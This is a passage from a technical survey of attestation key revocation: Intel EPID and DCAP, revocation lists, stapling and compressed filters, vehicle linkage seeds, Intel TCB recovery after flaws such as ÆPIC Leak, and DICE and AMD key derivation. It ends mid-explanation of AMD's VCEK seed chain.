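New entries on the signature list can't be used to check older signatures, because a signature contains proofs only for the entries that were on the list when the chip made it. If Intel lists a signature in November, a hospital would need the key's secret number, not just the new entry, to find out whether the same key signed a random-base attestation that the hospital accepted in June.

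### How anonymous Intel's deployment was

Intel used EPID to attest SGX, its technology for running software in protected areas of memory called enclaves. *SGX Secure Enclaves in Practice* (Aumasson and Merino, 2016) describes much the same guarantees as Brickell and Li: Intel would not know a chip's private key, nobody could identify the chip from a signature, and members could choose between linkable and unlinkable signatures.

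Swami disputed this picture the following year. A processor had to send Intel a permanent identifier to join a group, so it was not anonymous at that stage. Intel had a reason to check, because attestations from the whole group would be worthless if a machine that wasn't a genuine SGX processor could join. Swami argued that a different joining protocol could have satisfied Intel without revealing the identifier. However, identifying a chip when it joins does not by itself link it to its later signatures, because Intel does not see *f*.

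More seriously, the processor also encrypted its EPID private key and uploaded it to Intel as a backup. The encryption key came from two secrets in the chip. Intel kept a copy of one and said it did not keep the other. Swami could not establish whether the chip generated this second secret or received it from outside, and advised people to assume that Intel knew the private keys. Anyone with a chip's *f* can recognise its signatures by testing whether B^f equals *K*. Nothing Swami reports shows that Intel did this, but users had to trust Intel not to, and the anonymity proof does not cover an attacker who has the private key.

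Swami's claim that SGX signatures were never unlinkable seems too strong. Swami argued that the first 16 bytes of the value that sets the base always identified the company requesting the attestation. According to Intel's documentation, this value is 32 bytes long, so the other 16 can change with each signature. The fixed bytes identify the company to Intel but do not show that two signatures came from one chip.

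Intel also learned a good deal about its customers, because SGX processors encrypted their quotes so that only Intel's service could read and verify them. Chen and colleagues list what Intel could see for each attestation, including the company requesting it, possibly the company's internet address, which enclave was running and who had signed it. EPID hid the machine's identity from Intel but did not hide these details. Verifiers also had to trust the service's answer, and Swami warned that Intel could vouch for a false attestation if it chose to or was compelled to.

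Faonio, Fiore and colleagues (2020) note in *Subversion-resilient enhanced privacy ID* that EPID assumes honest hardware. A subverted chip could hide identifying information, or even its signing key, in signatures that look normal, and no choice of joining protocol would fix this weakness.

### Why data centres moved to per-machine certificates

According to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), the company chose an anonymous scheme to protect users' privacy and ran the attestation service itself because few such services existed. Large enterprises and service providers then asked to run their own. Intel responded with Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), a set of software tools and certificates. DCAP uses ECDSA, an ordinary elliptic-curve signature scheme, with the per-machine PCK certificates and CRLs described in the previous section.

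In a guide to DCAP, Intel gives four reasons why EPID and its online service did not suit some customers:

- Their machines could not reach internet services while running.
- They did not want to leave decisions about trust to another company.
- Their applications were widely distributed and worked better without a single point of verification.
- Their requirements conflicted with EPID's privacy properties.

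The guide does not explain the last reason further, but a data-centre operator would clearly want to know which of its servers produced an attestation. DCAP verifiers can use stored certificates and revocation lists, so they do not need to contact an Intel server during verification.

Checking for revocation also takes much less computation. A verifier with a CRL of 1,000 entries looks up one serial number, and the chip does no extra work. Intel can revoke a certificate without the private key or a suspicious signature if it knows which machine is compromised. But anyone who receives the certificate can recognise the machine, which matters less for a server than for a home computer.

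Chen and colleagues designed OPERA to keep the anonymity and remove the dependence on Intel. Anyone could run an enclave with published code that issued new EPID keys to other SGX machines, and companies could verify the resulting quotes themselves. But OPERA still relied on Intel's service to check periodically that the issuing machine was genuine and up to date.

Intel instead built its later servers for ECDSA. According to its support documentation, 3rd generation Xeon Scalable processors do not support EPID. Intel restricted the development version of its EPID attestation service for SGX in September 2024, after notifying customers, and shut down the service on April 2, 2025, leaving SGX with only ECDSA attestation. It explained that many of the older products had passed the end of their servicing lifetimes and that newer ones supported only DCAP. Customers could not verify EPID quotes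 themselves because only Intel's service could decrypt them.

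## Getting revocation status to offline verifiers and devices

An offline verifier has to work from a stored revocation list, which will not contain keys the vendor has revoked since the last download. The outdated copy in the TEE.fail sample tool has the same problem.

Devices sometimes need revocation status too. A connected car must know whether to trust a warning from the car ahead, and a revoked device may have to delete its own credentials. A verifier usually wants the latest status, but the owner of a revoked device may try to stop the device from receiving it.

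### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a thief can use a stolen key:

exposure window = detection delay + publication delay + refresh interval

Suppose a thief copies a key on March 1. The vendor notices after 20 days and publishes the revocation 2 days later, on March 23. A verifier that downloaded the old list just before that and keeps it for 30 days accepts the key until April 22:

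20 + 2 + 30 = 52 days

This is the worst case. Verifiers that download their lists at random times wait 15 days on average, which makes the average window 37 days. With daily downloads, the window would be at most 23 days. Hourly downloads would shorten it by less than another day, so the vendor would then gain more from detecting thefts sooner.

### Full lists and delta lists

*Revocation of X.509 certificates*, an overview by APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, examines a list of 1,562 revoked certificates from Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates. Let's Encrypt issued the list on April 22, 2026, and the next one was due nine days later.

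Each entry in that list takes about 37 bytes: 18 for the serial number, 13 for the date and 6 for formatting. A list of 10,000 revoked devices in the same format would take about 370 KB, plus a little for the signature and more for any optional fields, such as the reason for revocation. A data centre can download that in an instant, but it is a lot for a sensor with a slow radio. *V'CER* (2022), a proposal for networks of such devices, reports that on the web the list for the median certificate is 51 KB and the largest list is 76 MB.

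A delta list contains only the changes since an earlier full list. If the vendor revokes 50 more devices, the delta needs about 1,850 bytes for the new entries, so the vendor can publish updates more often. A verifier that missed the full list has to download that list before using the delta.

### The web's retreat from online queries

Even a response from the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which NVIDIA's verifiers use, may be old. The sample response in APNIC's overview is valid for seven days, and the issuer generally bases its responses on its current revocation list.

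Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because the issuer learns from each query which website someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Running the service also took considerable resources. According to heise online's *Schedule published*, the CA/Browser Forum, which sets the rules for website certificates, had already made OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory.

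Google's certificate authority announced a similar change for most of its certificates. It postponed the removal to May 1, 2026, because some users needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025). Google Trust Services' *Incident affecting OCSP* (2026) reports that a disruption affected its OCSP servers for 82 minutes two weeks before that date.

Privacy matters less for NVIDIA's server processors, but an offline verifier still can't make live queries.

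### Proofs that the device carries

The device can instead fetch its own revocation status and present it with its certificate, a technique called stapling on the web. The verifier then needs only the issuer's public key and a reliable clock.

A verifier that requires a recent stapled proof will reject a stolen key once the thief's last proof expires, because the thief can't get a new "good" response after the revocation. If the proof is optional, the thief can leave it out. APNIC questions the point of stapling, since a server that knows its certificate is revoked could refuse the connection, but only an honest server would do so.

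Some website certificates contain a "Must-Staple" instruction, which requires the server to supply proof that the certificate has not been revoked. Let's Encrypt stopped accepting requests for them in May 2025, according to *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*. When the hosting company WordPress VIP dropped stapling, it warned in *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025) that browsers would no longer consider Must-Staple certificates valid. It had checked that no active customer was using one.

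A carried proof can be very small. *PKI Scalability Issues* describes a scheme based on a one-way function *F*. For a certificate that lasts a year, the issuer picks a secret Y₀, applies *F* to it 365 times and puts the result in the certificate. On day *i*, if the certificate is still good, the issuer releases

Yᵢ = F³⁶⁵⁻ⁱ(Y₀)

On day 100, the verifier applies *F* to the released value 100 times and checks that the result matches the certificate. Nobody can compute the day 101 value from the day 100 value, because that would mean reversing *F*. An untrusted server can distribute these values, since it can withhold them but can't forge them. The drawbacks are that the issuer has to keep a secret for every certificate and can't change the daily interval after issuing the certificate.

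### Short-lived certificates

If a certificate lasts only a few days, the issuer can revoke it by refusing to renew it. APNIC quotes Langley's argument for using this approach on the web. The device can keep the same key and download a new certificate, and an outage of a few hours at the issuer does no harm.

The certificate's lifetime then replaces the refresh interval in the exposure window. With the same delays as before, a seven-day certificate limits exposure to 20 + 2 + 7 = 29 days. Let's Encrypt is reducing its certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45. That is still too long here, because a verifier that relied only on expiry could accept a stolen key for 67 days, longer than with a monthly list. APNIC doubts the reduction will improve security much, because attackers can exploit a stolen key within minutes.

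Withholding updates doesn't help a thief here, because it is the thief who needs a new certificate. But a legitimate device that stays offline for longer than the certificate's lifetime also can't attest until it reconnects.

### Compressed filters

A verifier only needs to check whether a particular certificate has been revoked, so it doesn't need a readable list of serial numbers. CRLite, the system in Mozilla's Firefox browser, stores revocation status in a compact filter. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) describes its current two-stage design.

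Suppose a vendor has issued 1,000,000 certificates and revoked 10,000. The first stage flags every revoked certificate, but also wrongly flags about 1 in 64 of the others, or roughly 15,500. The second stage stores one bit for each of the 25,500 flagged certificates to separate the revoked ones from the false alarms. The first stage needs about 6 bits per revoked certificate:

6 × 10,000 + 25,500 = 85,500 bits, or about 10.7 KB

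In Schanck's test with these numbers, the filter took 11.1 KB, about a thirtieth the size of the ordinary list. The theoretical minimum is 10.1 KB for revocations spread at random.

*Let's Revoke* (Smith, Dickinson and Seamons) proposed a simpler method. Each certificate contains a number that gives its position in a string of bits, and the bit at that position shows whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. The string takes up 125 KB for a million certificates, which Schanck compressed to 12.8 KB in a test.

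According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, Firefox users download an average of 300 KB a day to cover all known revocations, with updates every 12 hours. The full lists would total 300 MB. Chrome receives about 600 KB a day, which covers only about 1% of revocations, selected by Google. Mozilla considers such a selection unsafe because about half of all revocations give no reason.

A filter gives reliable answers only for certificates its maker knew about. Mozilla collects certificates from public logs, and Schanck found that its filters covered 93% of those that users of a test version of Firefox encountered. A chip vendor knows every certificate it has issued, so its filter would miss only those newer than the filter.

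Revoking many certificates at once can make a filter much larger. Schanck considers an issuer with 180 million certificates that revokes all 14 million from one week. Its share of the filter grows from 0.29 MB to 10.6 MB. If the filter groups certificates by expiry date as well as by issuer, the share stays at about 0.27 MB, because a short note can mark the whole week as revoked. A chip vendor that might have to revoke a whole production batch should therefore group its certificates by batch.

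### One entry for a car's whole series of certificates

Connected cars broadcast signed messages with their position and speed up to ten times a second. A car frequently switches between certificates to make tracking difficult. In the American design that Brecht, Therriault and colleagues describe in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018), a car might have 20 certificates a week. Revoking a year of one car's certificates by serial number would take 1,040 entries on a revocation list.

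The design reduces this to one entry. Two independent authorities each pick a random starting seed for the car and compute a new seed every week with a hash:

seed(i) = H(authority ID, seed(i − 1))

Each authority then encrypts the certificate's number *j* with that week's seed. Combining the two results with XOR gives a linkage value, which goes into the certificate. In simplified form:

linkage value(i, j) = E(seed₁(i), j) XOR E(seed₂(i), j)

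To revoke the car in week 40, the system publishes both of its seeds for that week. Other cars can then compute its linkage values for week 40 and every later week, and reject any message whose certificate contains one. Neither authority can track a car alone, and the published seeds do not reveal the car's earlier certificates because the hash cannot be reversed.

Brecht and colleagues estimate that a list of 10,000 revoked cars takes up about 400 KB, about the same as an ordinary list of 10,000 certificates. At 20 certificates per car, however, their list covers 200,000 certificates in the current week alone. Every receiving car has to compute those 200,000 values each week. A chip vendor could use the same method for machines that receive several certificates over their lives, but this would also revoke the certificates for later firmware, whose keys the thief may not have.

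Cars are often out of contact, so Brecht and colleagues propose distributing the list through roadside equipment, satellite radio and passing cars. They cite a simulation in which a single roadside unit supplied the Zurich area within a few hours. They assume that every car can store at least 10,000 entries. If the list grows longer, a car with limited storage has to choose which entries to keep, such as those for nearby cars or for keys that have become public. *Optimized Certificate Revocation List Distribution for Secure V2X Communications* (2017) made vehicle lists seven to nine times smaller with a simpler filter, which sometimes rejects an honest car.

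According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), Europe's system denies new certificates to a revoked car and lets its old ones expire. It has no revocation list for vehicles.

| Method | Data for 10,000 revoked devices | Example of how old the status can be | When contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | About 370 KB | 9 days (Let's Encrypt), 30 days (Intel) | The old list works until it expires |
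| Delta list | About 37 bytes per new entry | Depends on how often the issuer publishes | The last update works until it expires |
| Online query | One response per certificate checked | 7 days | The verifier gets no new answers |
| Carried proof | One proof per device | 1 day (hash scheme) | The device's last proof expires |
| Short-lived certificate | No list | The certificate's remaining lifetime | The device's certificate expires |
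| Compressed filter | About 11 KB (among 1,000,000) | 12 hours (Firefox) | The old filter misses new revocations |
| Linkage seeds | About 400 KB | Depends on how often the list reaches the car | The old list misses newly revoked cars |

### Orders that a device must carry out itself

Another approach is to order the revoked device to delete its own credentials. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) studies this for cars with a secure chip that holds the keys. An attacker who controls the rest of the car can discard the order before it reaches the chip.

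Earlier designs tried to prevent this by having the chip delete its credentials if regular keep-alive messages stop for too long. But an attacker can let the keep-alive messages through and block only the deletion orders. Putting both in one signed message would prevent this, because blocking a deletion order would also block the keep-alive and so trigger the deletion.

The chip also has to measure how long it has been waiting. Scopelliti and colleagues point out that secure chips often lack a trusted clock, so their design uses timestamps that the road infrastructure sends. They proved formally that the design limits how long a revoked car can keep using its credentials, even if an attacker drops or delays messages.

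A deletion order can stop a misbehaving device whose secure chip is intact, but it doesn't help once a thief has extracted the key, because the thief's computer will keep its copy even after the original chip deletes its own. To reject a stolen key, other devices still need a revocation list, a recent proof that the key hasn't been revoked, or an expiry date.

### How an offline device can recognise a stale list

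A signature on a revocation list proves who issued the list, but not that it is the latest one. An offline device has several ways to check whether its list is current, but an attacker who withholds updates can limit or defeat all of them.

**Trusted time.** The device compares the revocation list's expiry date with its clock. This works only if the owner can't set the clock back or stop it by removing the power. If the clock is reliable and an attacker withholds the next list, the device can detect that its current list has expired but can't identify keys revoked since that list was issued.

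A monotonic counter can go up but not down. The device uses one to store the number of the newest revocation list it has accepted, so after accepting list 42 it refuses an attacker's attempt to bring back list 41. But if the attacker withholds list 43, the counter stays at 42 and gives no sign that a newer list exists.

A device can challenge the issuer by sending a nonce and requiring a signed reply that contains the nonce and the current list number. An attacker can block the exchange, and a device without a clock can't tell how long it has been waiting. It could count its own work instead, for example by requiring a new reply after every 1,000 attestations it checks.

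**Couriered updates.** A courier can bring the revocation list on a storage device, much as new film discs bring revocation data to players that use AACS copy protection. The courier can arrive late, bring an old list or not come at all. A courier can also carry a challenge out and bring the reply back on the next visit. With weekly visits, the exposure window could grow by as much as seven days.

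Radio broadcasts can deliver revocation status to devices that have a receiver, instead of a courier doing so, but an owner can block the updates by disconnecting the antenna. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) describes one such broadcast proposal, RevCast.

### Fail-open or fail-closed

A device that has gone too long without an update can carry on (fail-open) or stop (fail-closed). It can't distinguish an attack from a broken cable, so it has to treat both the same way.

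Web browsers that used OCSP mostly failed open, meaning they accepted a certificate when they couldn't get its status. Helme explains in *CRLite finally a fix for broken revocation* that browsers had to allow for status servers being offline, since otherwise one failed service could have made websites unreachable. But an attacker with a stolen website key often needs control of the victim's network connection to use it, and can then also block the status query so that the browser accepts the revoked certificate.

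A fail-closed verifier would reject that certificate, but it would also reject valid ones during an outage at the issuer. During an outage like Google's, a verifier that needed a live answer for every check could have refused valid certificates for up to 82 minutes. Stored answers make such outages much less serious. A verifier that renews a seven-day answer halfway through its life can keep working for three and a half days without contacting the issuer.

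A grace period is a compromise between the two. Suppose the verifier in the first example keeps using its 30-day list for another seven days if it can't get a new one, and then stops:

20 + 2 + 30 + 7 = 59 days

The one-week grace period gives the staff time to repair the connection, but it also lets a thief who blocks updates keep using the key for that week. An unlimited grace period, which amounts to failing open, would let the thief use the key until its certificate expired.

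Failing closed also lets an attacker who can cut the connection eventually stop honest devices from working. A hospital deciding whether to release patient records should probably accept that risk, since it can send the records later. Failing closed is harder to justify for cars, because a car that refuses every message when its revocation list is old would also discard genuine collision warnings. Chips that need an expiring licence to keep running fail closed by design.

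## Restoring trust in a whole processor line after a flaw

When a flaw could expose the key of any processor in a line, revoking every certificate would also cut off honest owners. If a patch can fix the flaw, Intel can use TCB recovery instead. Intel releases the patch and gives verifiers a way to recognise the machines that have it, so that only unpatched machines lose trust.

### The recovery of February 10, 2026

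Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists the recovery that began on February 10, 2026 as number 21. It covers only Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for running whole virtual machines in protected memory. It goes through these steps:

1. Intel disclosed flaws in the TDX module, the Intel software that manages the protected virtual machines. The flaws involved reading and writing outside the intended areas of memory.
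2. Intel released corrected versions of the module for its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors. Many other recoveries require new microcode instead.
3. The correction gives the machine a new TCB level, which is a list of components and their SVNs. A higher SVN marks the corrected component.
4. Intel's certification service issued new certificates and new reference data, a signed file that shows verifiers which SVNs are current.
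5. The owner of each machine installs the new module.
6. If the software that runs the virtual machines can't replace the module while they are running, the owner restarts the machine.
7. When the machine next attests, the verifier compares its SVNs with the reference data and reaches a new verdict.

The February recovery required fairly little of owners. Some other recoveries require a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, which owners have to get from the machine's manufacturer, and some also require a full power cycle. SGX machines can sometimes load new microcode while running, but the owner must then shut down every enclave before the machine can adopt the higher SVN, and restart the enclaves afterwards. Intel also requires owners to register a machine again after any recovery that affects firmware other than the TDX module. The February recovery did not require this because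 it affected only that module.

Intel defines the possible verdicts as follows:

| Verdict | Latest patches installed? | What the machine still needs |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Yes | Nothing |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Yes | A change to its hardware settings |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Yes | Changes to the protected software itself |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Yes | Both of these changes |
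| OutOfDate | No | The patches |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | No | The patches and a change to its settings |

A fully patched machine can therefore still get a qualified verdict. One common reason is Hyper-Threading, which lets two programs share a processor core, because some fixes require the owner to switch it off. Intel notes that its reference data can't show whether an enclave contains the necessary software changes. A verifier that sees SWHardeningNeeded must check this itself, for example by matching the enclave's measurement to a version known to include them.

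### Twelve months before the new standard applies

Intel publishes the new reference data on the day of disclosure, but sends it at first only to verifiers that ask for "early" data or for that recovery by number. The default, which Intel calls "standard", changes a year later:

| Recovery | Early data available | Becomes the default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
| 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
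| 21 | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

Suppose a server has every patch except the new TDX module. A verifier using early data has rated it OutOfDate since February 2026, while a verifier using default data will rate it UpToDate until February 10, 2027. If the second verifier downloads its data the day before the change and keeps it for the full 30 days, it will accept the server until March 11, 2027, 13 months after Intel disclosed the flaws.

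Cloud operators want this delay because they need time to patch their whole fleet, and their customers may also have to update their own software. If the verdict changed at once, verifiers that require UpToDate would refuse machines whose owners had not had time to install the patch. Intel explains that its older EPID service had a single grace period for everyone, although some software vendors wanted a longer one and others wanted none. Verifiers with their own stored data can now set their own grace period.

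A year is long enough for recoveries to overlap. In March 2026, the early setting provided data for recovery 21, but the default data was still older than recovery 19. A company whose cloud provider had completed recovery 20 could not require exactly that level with either setting. In the notice *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel describes the solution, which is to let verifiers request the data for a recovery by its number.

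The delay gives attackers up to a year to exploit a publicly known flaw on machines that default verifiers still consider up to date. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, a blog post for the security company Fortanix, reports that old and new reference data were once valid together for at most six weeks, but that this overlap grew to six months for the March 2024 recovery and twelve months for the November 2024 recovery.

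Beekman also points out that Intel had signed both versions, and that a verifier could not tell from the signature alone whether a newer one existed. A cloud provider could therefore skip the patches for a year and supply the older data without its customers noticing. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of recovery numbers. The list only helps verifiers that check it. Fortanix has a commercial interest here because it sells products that do, but the weakness it described was real.

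A verifier can also set its own grace period. In one of Intel's sample policies, the verifier accepts an out-of-date machine until seven months after the date of its TCB level. A verifier can also reject machines affected by particular security advisories, however recent their patches. Until a correction in late 2025, Intel's verification library sometimes left TDX module advisories off the list it reported, so a policy that relied on the list could miss them, although the library's overall verdict was still correct.

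On August 11, 2026, six months before the February standard becomes the default, Intel published a high-severity advisory for the TDX module (Intel, 2026) and said it was planning another recovery for a flaw in Xeon 6 processors (Intel, 2026). Some operators move much faster than the default requires. Flashbots reported in *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) that it had fixed two of that day's flaws on its affected systems before they were publicly disclosed, though the hosts running BuilderNet had yet to be patched.

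### Three flaws that exposed attestation keys

Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak all let attackers obtain SGX attestation keys through software, without opening the machine. Intel could repair each flaw with microcode.

The Foreshadow attack (2018) exposed the contents of enclaves, including Intel's attestation keys. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, lists three generations of affected desktop processors, released from 2015 to 2017. New microcode cleared sensitive data from the processor's cache when an enclave stopped running, but owners also had to switch off Hyper-Threading to regain full trust.

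SGAxe (2020) used a flaw called CacheOut to extract attestation keys from the enclave that signs SGX quotes, which let the researchers sign false quotes. CacheOut also worked on some newer processors that Foreshadow had not affected. Intel again supplied microcode and carried out a TCB recovery, but according to van Schaik and colleagues, it released the fix three months after first acknowledging the flaw.

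Under EPID, a patched machine joined a new group and received a new attestation key. A thief with a key from before the patch could still sign, but only as a member of the old group, which Intel's service reported as GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE. A verifier that refused that status was protected.

ÆPIC Leak (2022) exposed enclave memory and attestation keys on two newer generations, Ice Lake and Rocket Lake. Researchers told Intel about it in December 2021, and it became public on August 9, 2022. Two months later, Intel's service still rated the affected machines as trusted. Intel had planned to complete the recovery by March 7, 2023, but moved the date up to November 29, 2022 after van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings. For some popular servers and desktops, recovery was not possible until January 2023.

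Even then, patched machines did not return to a plain UpToDate verdict. For ÆPIC Leak, Intel lists the verdict as SWHardeningNeeded, or ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded if Hyper-Threading is on.

### How long patches take to arrive

SGX is designed to protect enclaves even from the machine's own operating system, so Intel couldn't rely on the operating system to install security patches. It distributed them through BIOS updates from computer and motherboard manufacturers. SGX.Fail (van Schaik et al.) measured how long this took.

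Researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI, and searched them for the microcode that fixed six well-known SGX flaws. Of about 173,000 microcode updates, about 5,300 were the first to fix one of the flaws on a particular product. HP had patches for half of its products 25 days after disclosure, while Lenovo took 125 days. The median across the six manufacturers was 52 days. An earlier study of ordinary software found that developers had released fixes for 78.8% of flaws by the day of disclosure.

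The real delays were probably longer. The calculation counted only products that eventually got a patch, because manufacturers sometimes removed old updates and the team could not tell which products never received one. It also measured when a patch became available rather than when owners installed it. They usually have to install a BIOS update by hand, and a failed update can damage the motherboard. The team could not check BIOS versions remotely, but suspected that many machines stayed unpatched.

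Intel has caused some delays itself. After problems with the updates on some products, it postponed enforcement in 2022 from July 19 to a target date no later than April 18, 2023. In 2025, according to Scott_R_Intel in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, the early data published in mid-May required a BIOS update on machines that needed only a microcode update through the operating system. Intel planned to correct this for three processor lines on August 8 and for the others later. For almost three months, owners who had done everything necessary could not get the best verdict.

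### Secret Network's registration freeze

Secret Network, a blockchain that later featured in the WireTap work, relied on SGX to keep its transactions private. Every machine that joined received the same consensus seed, and anyone with the seed could derive the keys to all private transactions since the chain began. In October 2022, active validators, which propose new blocks, had to put up about $35,100. Other machines only had to pass attestation to join and receive the seed.

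van Schaik and colleagues bought a server affected by ÆPIC Leak and registered it. Intel's service still rated it as trusted, so the network sent it the seed. The researchers extracted both the seed and the server's EPID key. They decrypted only their own transactions, but someone else with the seed could have reconstructed every user's confidential balances and transfers. The theft did not let them take ordinary funds or create new tokens.

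According to the timeline on SGX.Fail, the study's website, the researchers contacted Secret Network on October 1, 2022. On October 4, its developers revoked the credentials they used with Intel's attestation service, so no new machine could obtain the report it needed to join. On November 2, they reopened registration to an allow-list of processor types that did not have the flaw. After Intel's recovery on November 29, they could also admit affected types with the new microcode.

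The allow-list used the EPID group number in each attestation report, which identifies the processor type and microcode version. Intel does not publish what the numbers mean, so Secret Network needed Intel's help to identify which groups to refuse. The list let the network exclude unsafe machines four weeks before Intel changed its own assessment of them.

The freeze still came 56 days after the flaw became public. In that time, anyone could have registered an affected machine, saved the encrypted seed and extracted it months or years later. Secret Network's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. An attacker could have avoided being included in that estimate by obtaining an attestation report from Intel for a second machine and using an existing node to prepare a copy of the seed for it, without registering the second machine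 on the blockchain.

TCB recovery could keep unpatched machines from joining, but it couldn't take back a seed the network had already sent. The network's design made the seed hard to replace. The developers planned to move to a new chain with a fresh seed, which would protect only future transactions. SGX.Fail suggests that such networks freeze registration automatically as soon as someone discloses a serious flaw, without waiting for Intel's verdict to change.

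### PowerDVD's outdated computers

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC. It used SGX to protect the decryption keys for AACS2, the discs' copy-protection system. CyberLink's server sent these keys to a customer's computer after checking the computer's attestation, but it also accepted computers that Intel had marked GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE.

van Schaik and colleagues took advantage of this with Foreshadow, by then a four-year-old flaw. They extracted the attestation key of an unpatched processor and used it to vouch for a copy of CyberLink's key-downloading program running outside SGX. CyberLink's server could not tell the difference and sent the keys. The researchers then played an ordinary disc in a different video player, on a Linux computer with no SGX support.

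Intel's recovery had worked as designed, since its service correctly reported the processor as out of date. CyberLink accepted it anyway, presumably because many customers would otherwise have had to update their BIOS before they could play discs they had bought. The researchers expected CyberLink to keep accepting out-of-date processors, and recommended that it limit the damage by giving each small group of customers its own AACS2 keys. If a copied film appeared online, CyberLink could trace the leaked key to a group and revoke that key for future discs.

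Stricter verification would not have helped customers whose computers no longer received patches. After regular updates end, Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee. Once Intel stops servicing a processor, it no longer checks that processor for flaws. According to Intel, from the next recovery onwards the processor does not receive a positive verdict when checked against the newest reference data.

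### Attacks on the memory connection

TCB recovery depends on Intel being able to fix the flaw. WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published in 2025, use a device placed on the connection between the processor and its memory. Intel acknowledges that both can expose SGX attestation keys, but considers such attacks outside the scope of its memory encryption, which gives limited secrecy against people with physical access and does not detect altered or replayed data. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security vulnerability. AMD also leaves invasive physical attacks out of its threat model.

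Intel offers an integrity-checking mode on its 5th generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that can add protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. Intel does not claim that this mode stops WireTap, which only reads the encrypted data. No microcode update can help against the later TEE.fail attack.

An UpToDate verdict is accurate but not very informative for these attacks. It shows that the machine has the latest patches, but the thief needs only physical access and suitable equipment. Even if Intel raised the SVN and issued new keys, a thief who still had the machine could repeat the extraction.

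Intel advises verifiers to consider how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and owners to show which platform certificates belong to machines they control, as in the ownership checks discussed earlier. This advice does not help a buyer of second-hand processors. Elod, who raised that case on Intel's forum, also asked whether such a machine needs a full TCB recovery or some other procedure, and whether a physical audit and a locked enclosure would be enough afterwards. Nobody had replied by November 2025.

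## Giving a compromised device a new identity

A thief still has the stolen keys after the device is patched, so the device also needs a new key. This key must depend on something the thief did not get, such as a deeper secret in the chip or a random number that the device generates after the theft.

### DICE: a separate secret for each layer of firmware

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, gives each layer of a device's firmware its own secret. The chip contains a device secret, a random value that differs from chip to chip. Only the first boot code, which the manufacturer builds into the chip, can read it. This code hashes the next layer of firmware, computes a secret for that layer, and then blocks access to the device secret until the chip restarts. Each layer does the same for the one above it:

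secret₁ = KDF(device secret, hash of layer 1)  
secret₂ = KDF(secret₁, hash of layer 2)  
secret₃ = KDF(secret₂, hash of layer 3)

Each layer also derives a key pair from its secret. In a common arrangement, the manufacturer certifies a public key derived from the device secret, and each layer then signs a certificate for the next layer's public key and hash. The highest layer signs the attestations. NVIDIA's H100 works similarly, with an attestation key that depends on a fused secret and on firmware measurements.

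Suppose a flaw in layer 2 lets a thief read secret₂. The thief can compute the keys of layers 2 and 3 and sign a certificate for any layer 3 firmware. But the thief cannot change the hash of the flawed release in layer 2's certificate, because layer 1 signed that certificate.

The manufacturer then releases a patched layer 2. When the device restarts, layer 1 hashes the new release and computes a different secret:

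new secret₂ = KDF(secret₁, hash of patched layer 2)

The thief can download the patch and compute its hash, but doesn't have secret₁, so can't compute the new secret. The device now has new keys for layers 2 and 3. Layer 1 signs the new certificate, so the manufacturer doesn't need to issue one. Verifiers only have to stop accepting the hash of the flawed release, because the stolen keys work until they do.

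| What the thief has | Keys the thief can compute | What gives the device safe keys |
|---|---|---|
| secret₂ | Layers 2 and 3, with the flawed layer 2 | A patch to layer 2 |
| secret₁ | Layers 1 to 3, with the flawed layer 1 | A patch to layer 1 |
| Device secret | Every layer, with any firmware | No firmware update |

A patch can't undo the theft of the device secret, because the thief can compute the device's new keys from the secret and the hash of the patch. The manufacturer can't change the secret either if it is stored in fuses.

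### AMD's fixed key

AMD's first two generations of EPYC server processors, Naples and Rome, relied on a Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), which each chip derived from a secret in its fuses. The CEK stayed the same for the life of the processor, whatever firmware it ran.

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) reported in *Insecure Until Proven Updated* that they had extracted the CEKs of three EPYC processors through flaws in the secure processor's firmware. As proof, they signed the paper's title with the keys so that anyone could check the signatures against AMD's certificates.

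AMD fixed the flaws, but the stolen keys remained valid. A cloud provider could also reinstall the old firmware, and its customers had no reliable way to tell which version a machine was running. An attacker could use the CEK of any affected chip, even one from a different machine than the one under attack, to pose as a legitimate destination for a virtual machine that a provider was moving between servers, and then decrypt the virtual machine's memory. Buhren and colleagues concluded that no software update alone could fix this.

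Researchers proposed that AMD derive the key from the firmware's version numbers as well as the chip's secret, and let only the on-chip bootloader read that secret. AMD can't update this bootloader once the chip has left the factory, so they stressed that its code should stay simple.

### AMD's chain of version keys

AMD adopted a similar idea for the VCEK (Versioned Chip Endorsement Key), the key that signs SEV-SNP reports. The chip starts from a secret root seed and, for each version number, computes a chain of seeds with the hash function SHA-384:

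seed(i − 1) = H(seed(i))

The chain starts at seed(255), the root seed. Reaching version *v* takes 255 − *v* hashes:

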